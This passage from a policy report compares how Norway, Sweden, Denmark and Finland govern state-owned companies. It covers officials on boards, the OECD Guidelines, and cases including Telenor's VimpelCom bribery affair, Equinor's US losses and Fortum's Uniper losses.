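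Ministers have a constitutional duty to inform the Storting, but this does not entitle them to confidential information from a company. The Storting cannot fairly blame a minister for not passing on something the minister neither knew nor had reason to know. A minister may therefore be safer knowing less, and Knudsen and Fagernæs come close to recommending this. They point out that a ministry may have grounds to limit the information it receives, because it can hardly ignore important information once it has it, even if the matter belongs to the board. This reasoning protects the division of roles, but it also gives officials a reason not to ask awkward questions.

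### The votes on oil sands and climate at Equinor

From 2009 onwards, environmental groups asked the shareholders' meeting of Equinor, which was called Statoil until 2018, to pull the company out of oil sands in Canada, where extraction causes high emissions. The meeting rejected the proposals. The state held about two thirds of the shares, enough to pass almost any resolution, and could have passed these by itself.

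Equinor's shareholders also rejected every climate resolution at their May 2020 meeting (Klesty, 2020, *Equinor's Shareholders Reject Climate Proposals from Activists*). The activist group Follow This wanted the company to align its emissions targets with the Paris Agreement. Other small shareholders wanted it to stop exploring in vulnerable areas such as the Barents Sea, or to turn its renewables business into a separate company. The board had recommended voting against all the proposals.

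These results fit the state's policy of leaving business strategy to the board, but they are weak evidence of restraint. A government that agreed with the board's strategy would have voted the same way, and Norway's large income from oil and gas gives it a reason to agree.

In 2025 Equinor's board asked shareholders to support its energy transition plan, which provided for higher oil and gas production. Equinor Out's *Strong shareholder opposition to Equinor’s climate rollback at the annual general meeting* (2025), an article on a campaign website, put support at 95 per cent of all votes. It also reported that 32 per cent of the shareholders other than the state had voted against the plan or abstained. The plan could not have reached 95 per cent without the state's votes, so the ministry took a position on strategy, as its policy allows when a board chooses to put an important matter to the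 owners.

Shareholders made ten proposals at that meeting, and none passed. One came from a Danish pension company, a Swedish insurer and the Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility (ACCR), an organisation that campaigns through shareholdings. The Norwegian state expects Equinor to work in line with the goals of the Paris Agreement, and the three asked the board to explain how its plan to produce more oil and gas was consistent with this expectation. According to ACCR's *Not stewardship but abdication* (2025), the ministry voted against the proposal, while 19 per cent of the non-state votes supported it. IPE, a news outlet for the pensions industry, reported that pension funds in Sweden, Denmark and Norway were disappointed with the meeting.

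This vote is more revealing than the earlier ones. The proposal was for the company to explain how it was meeting an expectation that the state itself had set, and company law clearly allows a majority to require such an explanation. It would not have stopped any oil project or taken a business decision away from the board. The ministry can put the same question in owner dialogue, so its vote does not prove it was indifferent to the answer. But an answer given there does not automatically reach the other shareholders or the public. ACCR had an interest in the outcome as one of the proposers, but its complaint that the state had gone beyond ordinary restraint has some merit.

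The ministry is stricter about executive pay. The law gives shareholders in listed companies a binding vote on the board's pay guidelines at least every four years, and an advisory vote each year on what executives received. The Norwegian Government has committed to voting, as a rule, against schemes that conflict with its published guidelines, and normally to explaining why. Voting against the board on pay does not intrude on the board's responsibilities, because the law expressly gives shareholders a vote on the matter.

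Shareholders put forward seven proposals at Equinor's meeting in May 2026, and the company announced that none had passed. It did not say how the state had voted, but the state cannot have supported any of them, since its votes alone would have been enough to pass them. Equinor Out's *Equinor AGM 2026* (2026) reported that 16.8 per cent of the non-state votes backed a Greenpeace proposal for targets in line with the Paris Agreement, and 10 per cent backed a proposal from the conservation group WWF to assess the risks of further exploration in the Barents Sea. Even the Greenpeace proposal therefore had the support of less than 6 per cent of all shares. No proposal that the ministry opposed could have passed, however the other shareholders voted.

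## Do Sweden, Denmark and Finland follow the same rule?

Denmark, like Norway, keeps ministry officials off company boards. Sweden appoints them as a general rule. Finland has appointed them even in listed companies, including an energy group that lost billions of euros in 2022 while the head of the state's ownership department was one of its directors. These practices differ even though the law in all four countries ranks the shareholders' meeting above the board.

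### Sweden puts its ownership officials on boards

The Swedish Government's *State Ownership Policy 2025* (2025) applies to every company in which the state has a majority. A special organisation within the Government Offices (the Swedish ministries) manages the state's shares, and "as a general rule" its employees sit on the companies' boards. The policy presents this as part of active ownership. The government does not nominate active politicians to the boards, citing the OECD's guidelines for state-owned companies.

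The rule doesn't set a number of officials per board. An unlisted company with majority state ownership need not report which directors are independent of the state, although the Swedish corporate governance code would otherwise require it. To count the officials, an outsider would have to look up each director's employer.

Sweden deals with the state's conflicting roles by typically having different units within the ministries manage companies and regulate them. At Swedfund, a state-owned development finance company, the finance ministry manages the ownership and nominates the board, while the foreign ministry is responsible for development policy. This separation weakens the Norwegian argument about impartiality but does less to address divided loyalty, since the policy expects every director to look after the company's best interests.

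Sweden's Government Offices recruit and propose directors for unlisted companies, and the shareholders' meeting elects them. In companies listed in Sweden, the state instead appoints or nominates a member of the nomination committee if its stake is large enough to justify this.

The Swedish state gives binding direction through a resolution of the shareholders' meeting. According to the Swedish Government, it mainly does so when a company has a public policy task from the Riksdag (the Swedish parliament), receives money from the state budget or is being restructured. It handles everything else through owner dialogue with the chair and the chief executive, which goes further than a Norwegian ministry's quarterly meetings in two situations. When a board wants new financial targets, it must first present them to the owner, who takes a final position before the board formally decides. The board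 must also tell the owner well in advance of a major change of strategy and ask for a special review, to which the owner replies in writing.

A Swedish ministry has two ways to learn of a big decision before a state-owned company's board takes it. If a state-owned power company wanted to sell its hydropower plants and build nuclear reactors instead, the board would still make the decision, but only after receiving a written opinion from the owner that elects it. An official on the board would probably have heard about the plan even earlier.

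Members of the Riksdag may also attend and ask questions at the shareholders' meetings of majority state-owned companies with at least 50 employees. If the state holds more than half of the votes, the company must let the public attend too.

### Denmark keeps officials off, but allows exceptions

Denmark's policy is the closest to Norway's. The Danish finance ministry's ownership policy, *Statens ejerskabspolitik* (2015), describes an arm's-length relationship between the state as owner and the board. It compares the state to an active institutional investor with a large stake in a listed company, not to a private owner involved in every part of a business. As a general rule, the state does not elect civil servants from the central administration to boards.

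Denmark's reason is the conflict of loyalty that worried Norway's justice ministry in 1963. A civil servant who sits on a board must serve the company as a director but also follow the minister's instructions.

Denmark's bar on putting officials from the owner ministry on company boards is a written government recommendation to all owner ministries, not a law, and it allows exceptions. One applies when a minister has a duty to supervise a company especially closely. If the state then puts an official from the owner ministry on the board, the legislation on that company must make clear whether the official takes orders from the minister while doing board work.

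A ministry should consider attaching an official to the board, without making them a director, before it uses this exception. Finansministeriet recommends this where a minister has a special need for more direct information about the board's work or for a way to express views to the board. The minister would gain much of what a board seat offers, and the official would not take on a director's duty to the company.

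The policy is more than ten years old but was still in use in April 2024, when Metroselskabet (2024), the Copenhagen metro company, reported whether it followed each of the recommendations. The state owns the company together with two municipalities.

In majority state-owned companies, the owner minister discusses the board's needs with its chair at least once a year and then finds any new directors. For most state companies, the minister must also involve the rest of the government. Companies with several owners may set up a nomination committee. The chair and most of the other elected directors should normally be independent of the owners.

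Denmark makes up for having no officials on boards mainly by requiring boards to inform the minister. Under a "no surprises" principle, the board of a wholly owned company must tell the minister in advance about any matter of major importance, such as an acquisition outside the current strategy. It must also discuss a new strategy with the minister before approving it. The ministry and the company meet at least twice a year, and the minister attends at least one meeting. They don't make decisions at these meetings, and Finansministeriet reserves substantial decisions by the owner for the shareholders' meeting.

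The duty to inform the minister is much weaker when there are private shareholders. The minister then normally learns nothing in advance unless the board judges that sharing the information is in the company's interest. In majority-owned companies, the ministry is supposed to consider an agreement with the other owners that would give it the same information it gets from a wholly owned company, but it cannot impose one.

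### Finland seats officials in listed companies

The Finnish state had holdings in 73 companies at the end of 2025, worth about €38 billion, according to the government's annual report on them, *Hallituksen vuosikertomus 2025 Liite 4 Valtion yhtiöomistus* (Valtioneuvosto, 2026). A department in the Prime Minister's Office manages the most valuable stakes and coordinates the ministries that manage the others. Parliament decides how far the state may reduce its share of the votes in each company, with thresholds at 100, 50.1 and 33.4 per cent. The government decides on purchases and sales, and the responsible ministry makes most other decisions as owner, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *State ownership steering and ownership policy*.

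Finland's current policy is a 2024 government resolution, *Sustainable growth through State Ownership*, which the Prime Minister's Office lists in its *Ownership steering data bank*. In practice, Maija Strandberg served on the boards of both the airline Finnair and the steelmaker SSAB while she was a senior official in the ownership department, according to a biography on FinancialReports. The state owned 55.8 per cent of Finnair and 6.5 per cent of SSAB at the end of 2025, so Finland does not limit such appointments to companies it controls.

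Officials also help to choose the other directors. At the energy company Fortum, the three largest shareholders each appoint one member of a nomination board, and the chair of the company's board is the fourth member. The Finnish state's appointee is an ownership official. In 2021 the Finnish state agreed that from spring 2022 it would support any unanimous proposal from such nomination boards. The Norwegian state remains free to vote against such proposals.

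Ministers can also give direction in the usual way, through the shareholders' meeting. The operating guidelines of Solidium, a wholly state-owned company that holds minority stakes in listed Finnish companies, allow the responsible minister to call a shareholders' meeting to adopt a position taken by a committee of ministers (Solidium, 2023).

### Fortum, Uniper and the losses of 2022

The Finnish state owns just over half of Fortum, which is listed in Helsinki. In March 2020 Fortum became the majority owner of Uniper, a German energy company with large operations in Russia. The takeover took years, and both Uniper and the Russian authorities resisted it at first. Clean Energy Wire's *Finnish utility Fortum takes majority stake in Uniper* put Fortum's total investment at up to €6.5 billion.

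On 26 January 2022, Fortum announced that its nomination board had proposed Kimmo Viertola, the head of the Finnish state's ownership department, as a director (Fortum, 2022). Viertola had chaired the nomination board until Strandberg replaced him two days earlier, but he took no part in choosing the candidates. All seven sitting directors counted as independent of the large shareholders, so Viertola would be the only director with ties to the state.

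Strandberg explained the choice in the same announcement by saying that the state had a strategic interest in Fortum, which was going through a major change of strategy, and could support it better through active board work. She added that the state's experience of influencing board work at Finnair, SSAB and the drinks company Anora had been positive, but did not mention Uniper.

The proposal came about a month before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so it cannot have been a response to the losses that followed. But Fortum's *Corporate Governance Statement 2022* (2023) reports that the board had already set up a temporary committee in December 2021 to monitor the group's liquidity, including Uniper's. Concern about liquidity may have made a board seat more attractive to the state, but nothing in the announcement confirms this.

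Shareholders elected Viertola on 28 March. By then the war had made Uniper's dependence on Russian gas a threat to Fortum. When deliveries fell, Uniper had to buy replacement gas at much higher prices to supply its customers. In a question to the government, the opposition politician Sanna Antikainen put Uniper's losses for the first half of 2022 at €12.4 billion and Fortum's resulting operating loss at €11.6 billion. Another speaker in the Eduskunta, the Finnish parliament, calculated that Fortum's equity had fallen by more than €12.3 billion in six months, to €1.3 billion.

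Members of parliament asked why the state had not used its majority. In April 2022, Harry Harkimo accepted that the state could not interfere in normal times, but pointed out that it owned more than half of Fortum, which owned more than 78 per cent of Uniper and chose its board (Eduskunta, *Suullinen kysymys Fortumin ja Uniperin kaasutoimituksista Venäjältä*, 2022). Answering a written question a month later, the minister for ownership, Tytti Tuppurainen, said that she and her officials talked to Fortum regularly, but that the two companies' boards and executives were responsible for their policies (Tuppurainen, *Vastaus kirjalliseen kysymykseen valtioyhtiö Fortumin aikeista kiertää Venäjälle asetettuja pakotteita*, 2022). A Norwegian minister could have given the same answer, even though Finland had an official on Fortum's board.

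In July, Fortum, Uniper and the German government agreed on a rescue package, but it soon proved too small. Fortum's announcement of 21 September, reprinted by Eurasia Review as *Fortum To Fully Divest Uniper To The German State*, put Uniper's accumulated gas losses at close to €8.5 billion. By then, the three had agreed that Germany would take over Uniper completely.

*Vastaus kirjalliseen kysymykseen Uniper-neuvotteluista* (Eduskunta, 2022), Tuppurainen's answer to Antikainen, sets out what the Finnish state was asked to approve. The ministerial committee on economic policy met twice on 14 September and again on 18 September. At the last meeting, after Fortum's board had judged the main terms to be in the interest of the company and all its shareholders, the committee took note of them and supported the state settling for them as majority owner. The answer did not address Antikainen's question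 about why the prime minister had not called the committee together in July, when the finance minister thought it necessary.

The state had nevertheless been closely involved. Its two aims for the negotiations were that neither Fortum nor its shareholders should put in more equity, and that Fortum should get back the loans and guarantees it had given Uniper. State representatives spoke with Fortum's executives, board and negotiators almost every day, and attended some of the talks. Tuppurainen travelled to Berlin in July for four meetings to explain and reinforce the Finnish position. This went far beyond the usual dialogue between an owner and a company, and most of it did not require an official on the board.

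The sale closed on 21 December. Germany paid €1.70 a share, about €0.5 billion in all, and Uniper repaid a €4 billion loan from Fortum. The governance statement records two shareholders' meetings in 2022, and there is no sign that either voted on the sale. The extraordinary meeting in November dealt with an issue of free shares to Solidium, which needed a qualified majority. So the state made its most important decision as an owner that year through a committee of ministers rather than at the shareholders' meeting, where its votes had legal force.

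A week after the sale agreement, Viertola and Strandberg (2022), in *Finavia ja valtionyhtiöiden riskienhallinta*, told parliament's Audit Committee that a company's board and executives were responsible for its risk management. They said that if the ownership department looked more deeply into the risk management of a single company, "even Fortum", the owner might breach company law, the governance code and the government's own policy. This put Viertola in an awkward position, because he was also a director of Fortum at the time. The law they cited requires the board of a listed company to monitor how well its risk management works, so he had to examine Fortum's risk management as a director while arguing that the owner should not.

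The seat gave Viertola access. Fortum's board met 42 times in 2022, and he was one of six directors on a special committee on the geopolitical crisis, which met another eight times. It is harder to tell whether his presence changed any decision. He joined two years after Fortum had gained control of Uniper, too late to affect the purchase, and the state was in daily contact during the rescue, so the influence of one director among nine is hard to isolate.

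Finland kept an ownership official on Fortum's board. In January 2023 the nomination board proposed that Viertola leave along with the chair and three other members, and it named Strandberg among six new candidates (Fortum, 2023). Shareholders elected her in April. She then joined the audit and risk committee, and another ownership official took her place on the nomination board (Fortum, 2023). She later became head of the ownership department, and her company profile, Fortum's *Maija Strandberg*, lists both roles.

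In *Finnish taxpayers pay the price for Fortum’s Uniper debacle* (2023), the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, a research group, put the accounting loss alone at €5.8 billion and argued instead that the government or parliament should monitor and approve strategic investments by state utilities. Under such a rule, politicians could have stepped in before Fortum bought Uniper. But they would also have had a veto over the strategic investments of a listed company in which private investors held almost half of the shares, and ministers in 2020 might not have judged the Russian risk any better than the board did.

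### The same company law, four arrangements

Swedish, Danish and Finnish company law divide power much as Norwegian law does. Finansministeriet calls the shareholders' meeting the company's highest body, and Fortum's governance statement uses nearly the same words. In Sweden, owners also exercise their influence through the meeting and can use it to instruct the company.

This ranking gives a majority owner a great deal of power without a seat on the board, which helps explain how Norway and Denmark can manage without one. The ranking does not require them to do so, since the shareholders' meeting can lawfully elect an official as a director. A government can adopt or drop the Norwegian rule without changing the balance of power between owners and board.

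| | Norway | Sweden | Denmark | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry officials on boards | No | Yes, from the ownership organisation, as a general rule | No, as a main rule, with exceptions | Yes, including in listed companies |
| Basis | Personnel handbook and long practice | Ownership policy of 2025 | Ownership policy of 2015 | Appointments at Fortum, Finnair and SSAB |
| Politicians on boards | Ministers barred as a general rule; members of parliament barred, with one exception | The government does not nominate active politicians | The recommendation on state employees does not cover them | The Prime Minister's Office gives no rule in its overview |
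| Who proposes directors | Owner ministry, or a nomination committee in most partly owned companies | Government Offices, or a nomination committee in listed companies | Owner minister, usually with the government; a committee is optional if there are several owners | At Fortum, a nomination board with members from the three largest shareholders |
| How the owner gives direction | Votes at the shareholders' meeting; non-binding owner dialogue | Votes at the meeting; owner dialogue; written opinions on major changes of strategy | Votes at the meeting; regular talks; advance notice from wholly owned companies | Votes at the meeting; regular talks; officials take part in board decisions as directors |

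## What do the OECD Guidelines ask of a state that owns companies?

The OECD's Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises support much of what Norway does. Under them, a state should vote its shares, choose directors on merit and leave management to the board. Norway is stricter than the OECD about who may be a director. The OECD advises against putting ministers on boards. It accepts civil servants on certain conditions, and most of the countries it surveys allow them.

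### A standard without penalties

In June 2002 an OECD steering group asked a working group of member countries to draft non-binding guidelines for state-owned companies. The OECD consulted directors, chief executives, state auditors, unions and members of parliament, and adopted the first edition in 2005. It revised the guidelines in 2015 in response to the companies' expansion abroad and changing expectations about sustainability, according to *Twenty Years of OECD Guidelines for State-Owned Enterprises*, a short history by GUBERNA, the Belgian institute for company directors. The OECD Council adopted the current edition on 3 May 2024.

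The Guidelines are non-binding recommendations from the OECD Council, and a government that ignores them risks an unfavourable review but no sanction. Governments that adhere to the Guidelines should "take due account" of them, but national law comes first. The Guidelines describe intended results and leave each government to decide how to reach them, because "no one size fits all". The background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2025) lists country reviews and exchanges of experience as follow-up, and schedules the next report to the Council for 2029.

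### Which companies the Guidelines cover

In its 2022–23 white paper, the Norwegian Government described the 2015 edition as applying only where the state is the controlling owner. Control is still the test in the 2024 edition, but it does not require a majority stake. A company counts as a state-owned enterprise if the state ultimately holds most of the voting rights or has "an equivalent degree of control". The OECD gives several examples of how a state might get such control without a majority:

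- the power to appoint most of the directors, or the chief executive
- veto rights that give the state decisive influence
- an agreement with other shareholders
- direct and indirect stakes that together add up to control

Equinor and Telenor clearly count as state-owned enterprises under the Guidelines, because the Norwegian state has a majority in each. The state has only a blocking minority in DNB, so DNB counts only if other facts show that the state controls it.

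If a government received 5 per cent of a frontier AI company in ordinary shares, with no special rights, the company would not be a state-owned enterprise, so the Guidelines would give the government almost no guidance on how to behave as an owner. The Guidelines are written for owners with control, though one phrase in the annotations, which explain them in more detail, calls for a state to be "an informed and active shareholder when holding a minority post".

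The company might, however, count as state-owned if the 5 per cent came with the right to appoint the chief executive or a veto over the company's main decisions. The OECD would then expect the government to stay out of its management. A government that bought a stake to decide when new models are released would therefore be using its ownership in a way the OECD advises against. The government could set conditions for releases by law instead.

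The OECD does accept golden shares, which can give a state veto rights, where they are strictly necessary to protect essential public interests, such as public security, and proportionate to that purpose. A veto over the sale of an AI company to a hostile state would probably pass this test, but a veto over every product launch probably would not.

The Guidelines normally do not cover two kinds of holding. The first is a non-controlling stake that the government holds through asset managers or pension funds to which it has assigned the voting rights. The second is control that a government acquires for a limited and well-defined period through a bankruptcy or similar proceeding.

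### What the owner should do and what it should leave alone

Under the OECD Guidelines, a state should be an active owner. It should attend shareholders' meetings and vote, or at least explain why it did not. It should help nominate directors through an open process, based on a description of the skills the board needs. It should also tell companies what it expects on financial targets, capital structure, risk and sustainability, and monitor the results, for example by comparing each company with similar private firms.

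The state can set objectives in a formal mandate for a company it owns outright. If the company has other owners, the state should normally communicate its expectations as any large shareholder would. For example, a government that owned all of a frontier AI company could tell the board how much risk of model theft it would accept, and the board would choose the security measures.

The Guidelines ask the state to give companies full operational autonomy and "refrain from intervening in the management of SOEs" (state-owned enterprises). The state should not direct whom they hire, and the board should have the power to appoint and remove the chief executive. In the OECD's survey of national practice, *Ownership and Governance of State‑Owned Enterprises 2024*, only 60 per cent of jurisdictions expected boards to appoint the chief executive. Norway reported that it leaves the choice strictly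 to the board, whereas in Türkiye the president decides.

On some points the OECD asks for more restraint than Norwegian law requires. It advises in its annotations that directors should "only be removed for good cause" and that elections should not affect the timing of their appointment or departure. Norwegian shareholders need no reason to remove a director, so a new government could lawfully replace a board merely because it preferred other people, though this would go against the OECD's advice.

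The OECD also advises states to change a company's objectives only when its mission has changed fundamentally. The annotations allow for changes that circumstances may sometimes require, as long as the state does not make them often. This advice suits a railway better than an AI company, whose risks can change considerably within a year.

The owner should keep accurate records of its contact with companies and publish which types of decision it can give instructions on. Companies should be able to report officials who overstep their role. These safeguards would make informal signals from a ministry easier to trace.

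### Ministers and civil servants as directors

The Guidelines are not binding, but their main provision on conflicts of interest says that politicians who can materially influence the operating conditions of state-owned companies "should not serve on their boards". The annotation lists heads of state and government, ministers, secretaries of state, heads of regulatory agencies and the deputies of all of these, and warns that their presence on a board would "cast serious doubts on the independence of their judgment".

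Civil servants and other public officials, by contrast, may be directors if the state chooses them for their merits and holds them to rules on conflicts of interest. The annotations add that these officials must be as competent as other directors and carry the same legal responsibilities. Under the annotations, they also must not take part in regulatory decisions about the company, have obligations that would stop them from acting in its interest, or serve as "a conduit for political influence" beyond the state's role as owner.

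The OECD also says that states should avoid electing "an excessive number of board members from the state administration", especially in commercial companies, and that boards should have enough independent directors to balance these officials. It gives no figure for what is excessive.

| Person | OECD Guidelines of 2024 | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers | Should not serve | Barred as a general rule |
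| Members of parliament | Should not serve if they can materially influence the company's operating conditions | Barred, unless they are not expected to stand for re-election |
| Civil servants | May serve on conditions, but not in excessive numbers | Barred if their ministry or agency regularly handles matters important to the company; in practice the state has no representatives on boards |
| Former politicians | A fixed waiting period for those who could influence the company | May serve, though the state can impose a waiting period |

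Norway is stricter than the OECD Guidelines about civil servants serving on company boards. Under the Guidelines, a qualified official who manages the state's shares in a power company and has no role in energy regulation could serve as a director, but Norway would not allow it. Finland's decision to seat the head of its ownership department on Fortum's board was therefore compatible in principle with the OECD's approach.

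The OECD also recommends limiting what a state learns from an official on the board. Owners should respect the confidentiality of board discussions, and strict limits should apply to passing information on. As a shareholder, the state should get no more information than its shares entitle it to. An official who followed this advice would know a great deal about the company but could tell the ministry very little, which would remove much of the advantage of a board seat. In practice, though, an official is unlikely to forget what they heard in the boardroom when they return to the ministry.

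### How many countries allow officials on boards

The 2024 survey found that most jurisdictions allow career civil servants to serve on the boards of state-owned enterprises. A table of 50 countries in its annex marks civil servants as eligible in at least 32, and elected politicians as eligible in 12. The Norwegian rule is unusual, but the OECD marks only former politicians as eligible in Chile, Japan and the Netherlands as well as in Norway.

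The table shows roughly what rules permit, but it is a poor guide to what governments do. It marks Danish civil servants as eligible, although Denmark's main rule keeps them off boards. It also lists elected politicians as eligible in Sweden, where the government does not nominate active politicians. It places France among the countries that allow none of the groups, although, according to another part of the same annex, the French state votes on some chief executives through its representative on the board. The OECD cautions that politicians might not sit on boards in practice even where no formal ban exists. The figures date from 2024. The OECD's *Ownership and Governance of State‑Owned Enterprises 2026*, published in October 2026, examines 58 economies and again covers board governance.

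The OECD does not seem to treat having officials on boards as a failing in itself. In 2022–23, it and the European Commission graded countries on several aspects of their state-owned companies' boards. Norway and Denmark keep officials off these boards, but they got the same grade as Sweden and Finland for safeguards against conflicts of interest. It was the second of four grades, which means that each country's practice matched the OECD's standard for some companies but not all.

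Finland did better than Norway on another measure. Only Finland and Greece had a definition of an independent director that met the OECD's benchmark and applied to all state-owned enterprises. The definitions in Norway and 25 other jurisdictions fell short, most often because they set no limit on how long an independent director could serve. A country can evidently define independence well and still put officials on boards, provided it does not classify them as independent.

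### What changed in 2024

The OECD cited the growing size and strategic importance of state-owned companies as a reason for the revision. According to the 2024 survey, they made up 126 of the world's 500 largest companies by revenue in 2023, compared with 34 in 2000. The revision strengthened the provisions on fair competition, integrity and transparency, clarified which companies the Guidelines cover, and added a chapter on sustainability that absorbed an older one on stakeholders.

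The revision also defined independent directors more strictly, excluding civil servants, other public officials and elected politicians. In August 2023 the Frankfurt School (2023), a German business school, criticised the draft for requiring "an independent mindset" and sufficient competence only of independent directors. It argued that every director needs both, and noted that the OECD's annotations expected all directors to act independently. This matters most for officials, because civil servants can never meet the definition and so the requirements do not apply to them.

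The OECD's reply has to be inferred from the final text, where the definition follows the school's suggested wording on directors' pay but still mentions an independent mindset only for independent directors. Other provisions partly fill this gap. Every director must have relevant qualifications, treat all shareholders even-handedly, and not act as the representative of whoever appointed them. The criticism of the definition is correct, but the Guidelines as a whole do not set a lower standard of conduct for officials.

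In its foreword to the new edition, the OECD (2024) also states that the revised Guidelines should help state-owned enterprises contribute to "sustainability, economic security and resilience". The foreword names fair competition and high standards of conduct as the means, not tighter government control of companies that matter for national security, which the phrase "economic security" could suggest. The corresponding aim in the Guidelines' introduction mentions sustainability, resilience and long-term value, but not economic security.

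On security, the annotations accept that a state may limit a company's activities to stop it from exporting sensitive technologies, provided that the limits relate to its main business and leave the board enough autonomy. They also recognise national control of particular industries as a common reason for state ownership. Neither provision makes an exception to let ministers sit on the boards of strategic companies.

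The competition rules in the Guidelines could restrict a government more than the language on security frees it. Under the Guidelines, state-owned enterprises should not get energy, land or access to data on better terms than their private competitors, and the officials who regulate an industry should be separate from those who manage the state's shares in it. If a frontier AI company came under state control, a government that followed this advice could not give the company cheap electricity or privileged access to public records. It also could not let the same office vote the company's shares and judge the safety of its models.

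## How did the state find out and act when its companies went wrong?

The telecoms company Telenor got into serious trouble abroad twice in ten years, first over bribes in Uzbekistan and then over customer data in Myanmar. The Norwegian state owned about 54 per cent of the company both times. Officials met Telenor often and asked many of the right questions, but they learned the most important facts late, after newspapers had reported part of each story. Between the two cases, a newspaper also revealed how much the oil company Equinor had lost in the United States.

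### Telenor and the bribes in Uzbekistan

Telenor owned about a third of the shares in VimpelCom, an international mobile phone company. The Norwegian trade ministry was two steps away from VimpelCom, since the ministry voted at Telenor's shareholders' meetings and Telenor voted at VimpelCom's. Telenor kept less distance than the state did and had its own people on VimpelCom's board, including Telenor's chief executive, Jon Fredrik Baksaas.

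The case concerned payments to Takilant, a company based in Gibraltar, that VimpelCom made in connection with its business in Uzbekistan. The newspaper Dagens Næringsliv wrote about the payments in 2012, and Klassekampen took up the story in 2014. According to *Telelisense fra diktatordatter* ("Telecoms licence from a dictator's daughter"), Klassekampen's account of its own work, the paper's articles led Baksaas to leave VimpelCom's board.

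On 18 February 2016 VimpelCom settled with the American and Dutch authorities. It admitted breaking anti-corruption rules in Uzbekistan and agreed to pay $795 million in fines and confiscated gains, as the trade minister told the Storting in Nærings- og fiskeridepartementet's *Telenor sin redegjørelse om avtalen VimpelCom har inngått* (2016). Telenor (2016) told the ministry that VimpelCom had also paid more than $30 million in sponsorships and charitable donations, some of which could be linked to licences or other business interests in Uzbekistan.

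In January 2015 the trade minister, Monica Mæland, told the Storting's scrutiny committee that she had discussed social responsibility and VimpelCom's business in Uzbekistan with Telenor at eight meetings (Nærings- og fiskeridepartementet (2015)). Some were ordinary quarterly meetings, and the ministry had asked for others specifically about this case. She had also requested written accounts. Telenor presented itself as a critical shareholder in a briefing to Mæland, listing 11 occasions since 2006 on which it said it had put pressure on VimpelCom's board, according to the news site newsinenglish.no.

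Mæland said that she could not force Baksaas or Telenor's chair, Svein Aaser, to give more details, newsinenglish.no reported. This was true of owner dialogue, but the state could have used its majority at a shareholders' meeting to order disclosure or an investigation. Telenor's leaders also invoked a duty of confidentiality, and an order from Telenor's owners might not have given the state access to VimpelCom's board papers. But it could have covered what Telenor's employees had told its executives, which turned out to be the most important information.

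In 2011 a Telenor employee working at VimpelCom had raised concerns about possible corruption with Telenor executives. Deloitte later reviewed how Telenor had handled its stake in VimpelCom. Total Telecom's *Telenor execs resign as weaknesses in Vimpelcom case come to light* gives the dates on which the concerns moved upwards:

| When | Who learned of the employee's concerns |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Executives at Telenor |
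| March 2014 | Baksaas, the chief executive |
| Later in 2014 | Telenor's board |
| October 2015 | The trade ministry |

The chief executive learned of the concerns after about three years, and the owner after four. Baksaas and the board already knew of them when the Storting committee held its first hearing on 14 January 2015. In the same parliamentary session, the committee delivered its report on Telenor and the ministry's conduct as owner, *Innstilling fra kontroll- og konstitusjonskomiteen om sak om Telenors håndtering i VimpelCom-saken*. The Storting therefore dealt with the ministry's conduct before the ministry had heard of the concerns.

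### How the chairman lost his position

In October 2015 Aaser and Telenor's new chief executive, Sigve Brekke, revealed that the company's leadership had not shared all its information. Mæland then said she lacked confidence in Aaser, who resigned on 30 October. The newsinenglish.no headline *Government fires Telenor chairman* describes the event as most people understood it. In Telenor's announcement, Aaser said that he and the ministry had disagreed on how to handle VimpelCom, and that he had told Mæland of his decision to resign.

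Mæland spoke outside a shareholders' meeting, so her statement could not legally dismiss anyone. Telenor also had a corporate assembly that elected its board, so even a shareholder vote would have worked only indirectly and taken weeks. Aaser left at once because a chair can hardly carry on after losing the majority owner's confidence.

Because Aaser resigned, the state did not formally break the rule that it decides only by voting. In practice, the minister had made one of the most important decisions an owner can make. The state's voting power was enough to bring it about without a vote, so no other shareholder had a chance to vote on it.

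The Storting committee reopened the case and held a second hearing on 27 May 2016. Its chair, Martin Kolberg, had already accused Baksaas and "the Telenor system" of using taxpayers' resources to cover up the truth. In his opening remarks, Kolberg distinguished parliamentary scrutiny from a criminal case and said that an ongoing investigation did not automatically prevent the Storting from dealing with important questions (Stortinget, *Åpen høring i kontroll- og konstitusjonskomiteen 27. mai*, 2016). Baksaas admitted at the hearing that he had not fully shared the suspicions about bribery, and that neither he nor Aaser had fully informed the minister (newsinenglish.no).

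Other executives resigned after Deloitte's review. Telenor changed its board committees, improved training for directors and staff, and began to monitor its subsidiaries more closely. It also set up a hotline whose reports of misconduct also go to someone outside the company. These measures address the main failure in the case, which was that the executives who received a warning did not pass it on.

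An official on Telenor's board would probably have known about the warning by the end of 2014, up to a year before the ministry did. The official would not have known in 2011, because the executives did not tell the board either. The ministry might not have benefited, though, because directors must keep the board's discussions confidential. When the minister spoke to the Storting in January 2015, her own official might have known about the warning without having the right to tell her.

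The VimpelCom case also gives reason to doubt how much a board seat achieves. By Telenor's account, the settlement documents confirmed that VimpelCom's board had known about Takilant's ownership and had asked for legal advice. This does not prove that Telenor's nominees knew the payments were bribes. But VimpelCom paid the bribes even though Telenor had nominees on its board, the kind of access that the Norwegian state denies itself.

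### Equinor's losses in the United States

Equinor expanded into American shale oil and gas from 2008, and in 2011 it bought the producer Brigham Exploration for $4.4 billion. In May 2020 Dagens Næringsliv reported that the company had lost about NOK 200 billion in the United States. The accumulated accounting loss for 2007 to 2019 was $21.5 billion. The state owned 67 per cent of the shares, so it bore about $14.4 billion of this.

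Equinor had published large write-downs in its results for years, so these losses were not hidden the way the warning at Telenor was. But readers of the accounts could not easily see what the American business had cost in total, and a newspaper brought the sum to public attention.

Equinor hired the accounting firm PwC to review the business and published its report in October 2020. PwC wrote that Equinor had pursued growth based on optimistic price forecasts and had weak controls in its American onshore operations. Equinor's chair, Jon Erik Reinhardsen, kept his position, unlike Aaser at Telenor. A plausible reason is that Aaser had lost the minister's trust over what he told her, whereas Equinor's board had mainly presided over bad investments, many of which were made before Reinhardsen arrived in 2017.

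It is harder than in the Telenor cases to establish what the owner ministry, then the Ministry of Petroleum and Energy, knew before the newspaper did. Since quarterly meetings cover a company's results, officials must at least have known about the larger write-downs, but they may not have received a running total for one country.

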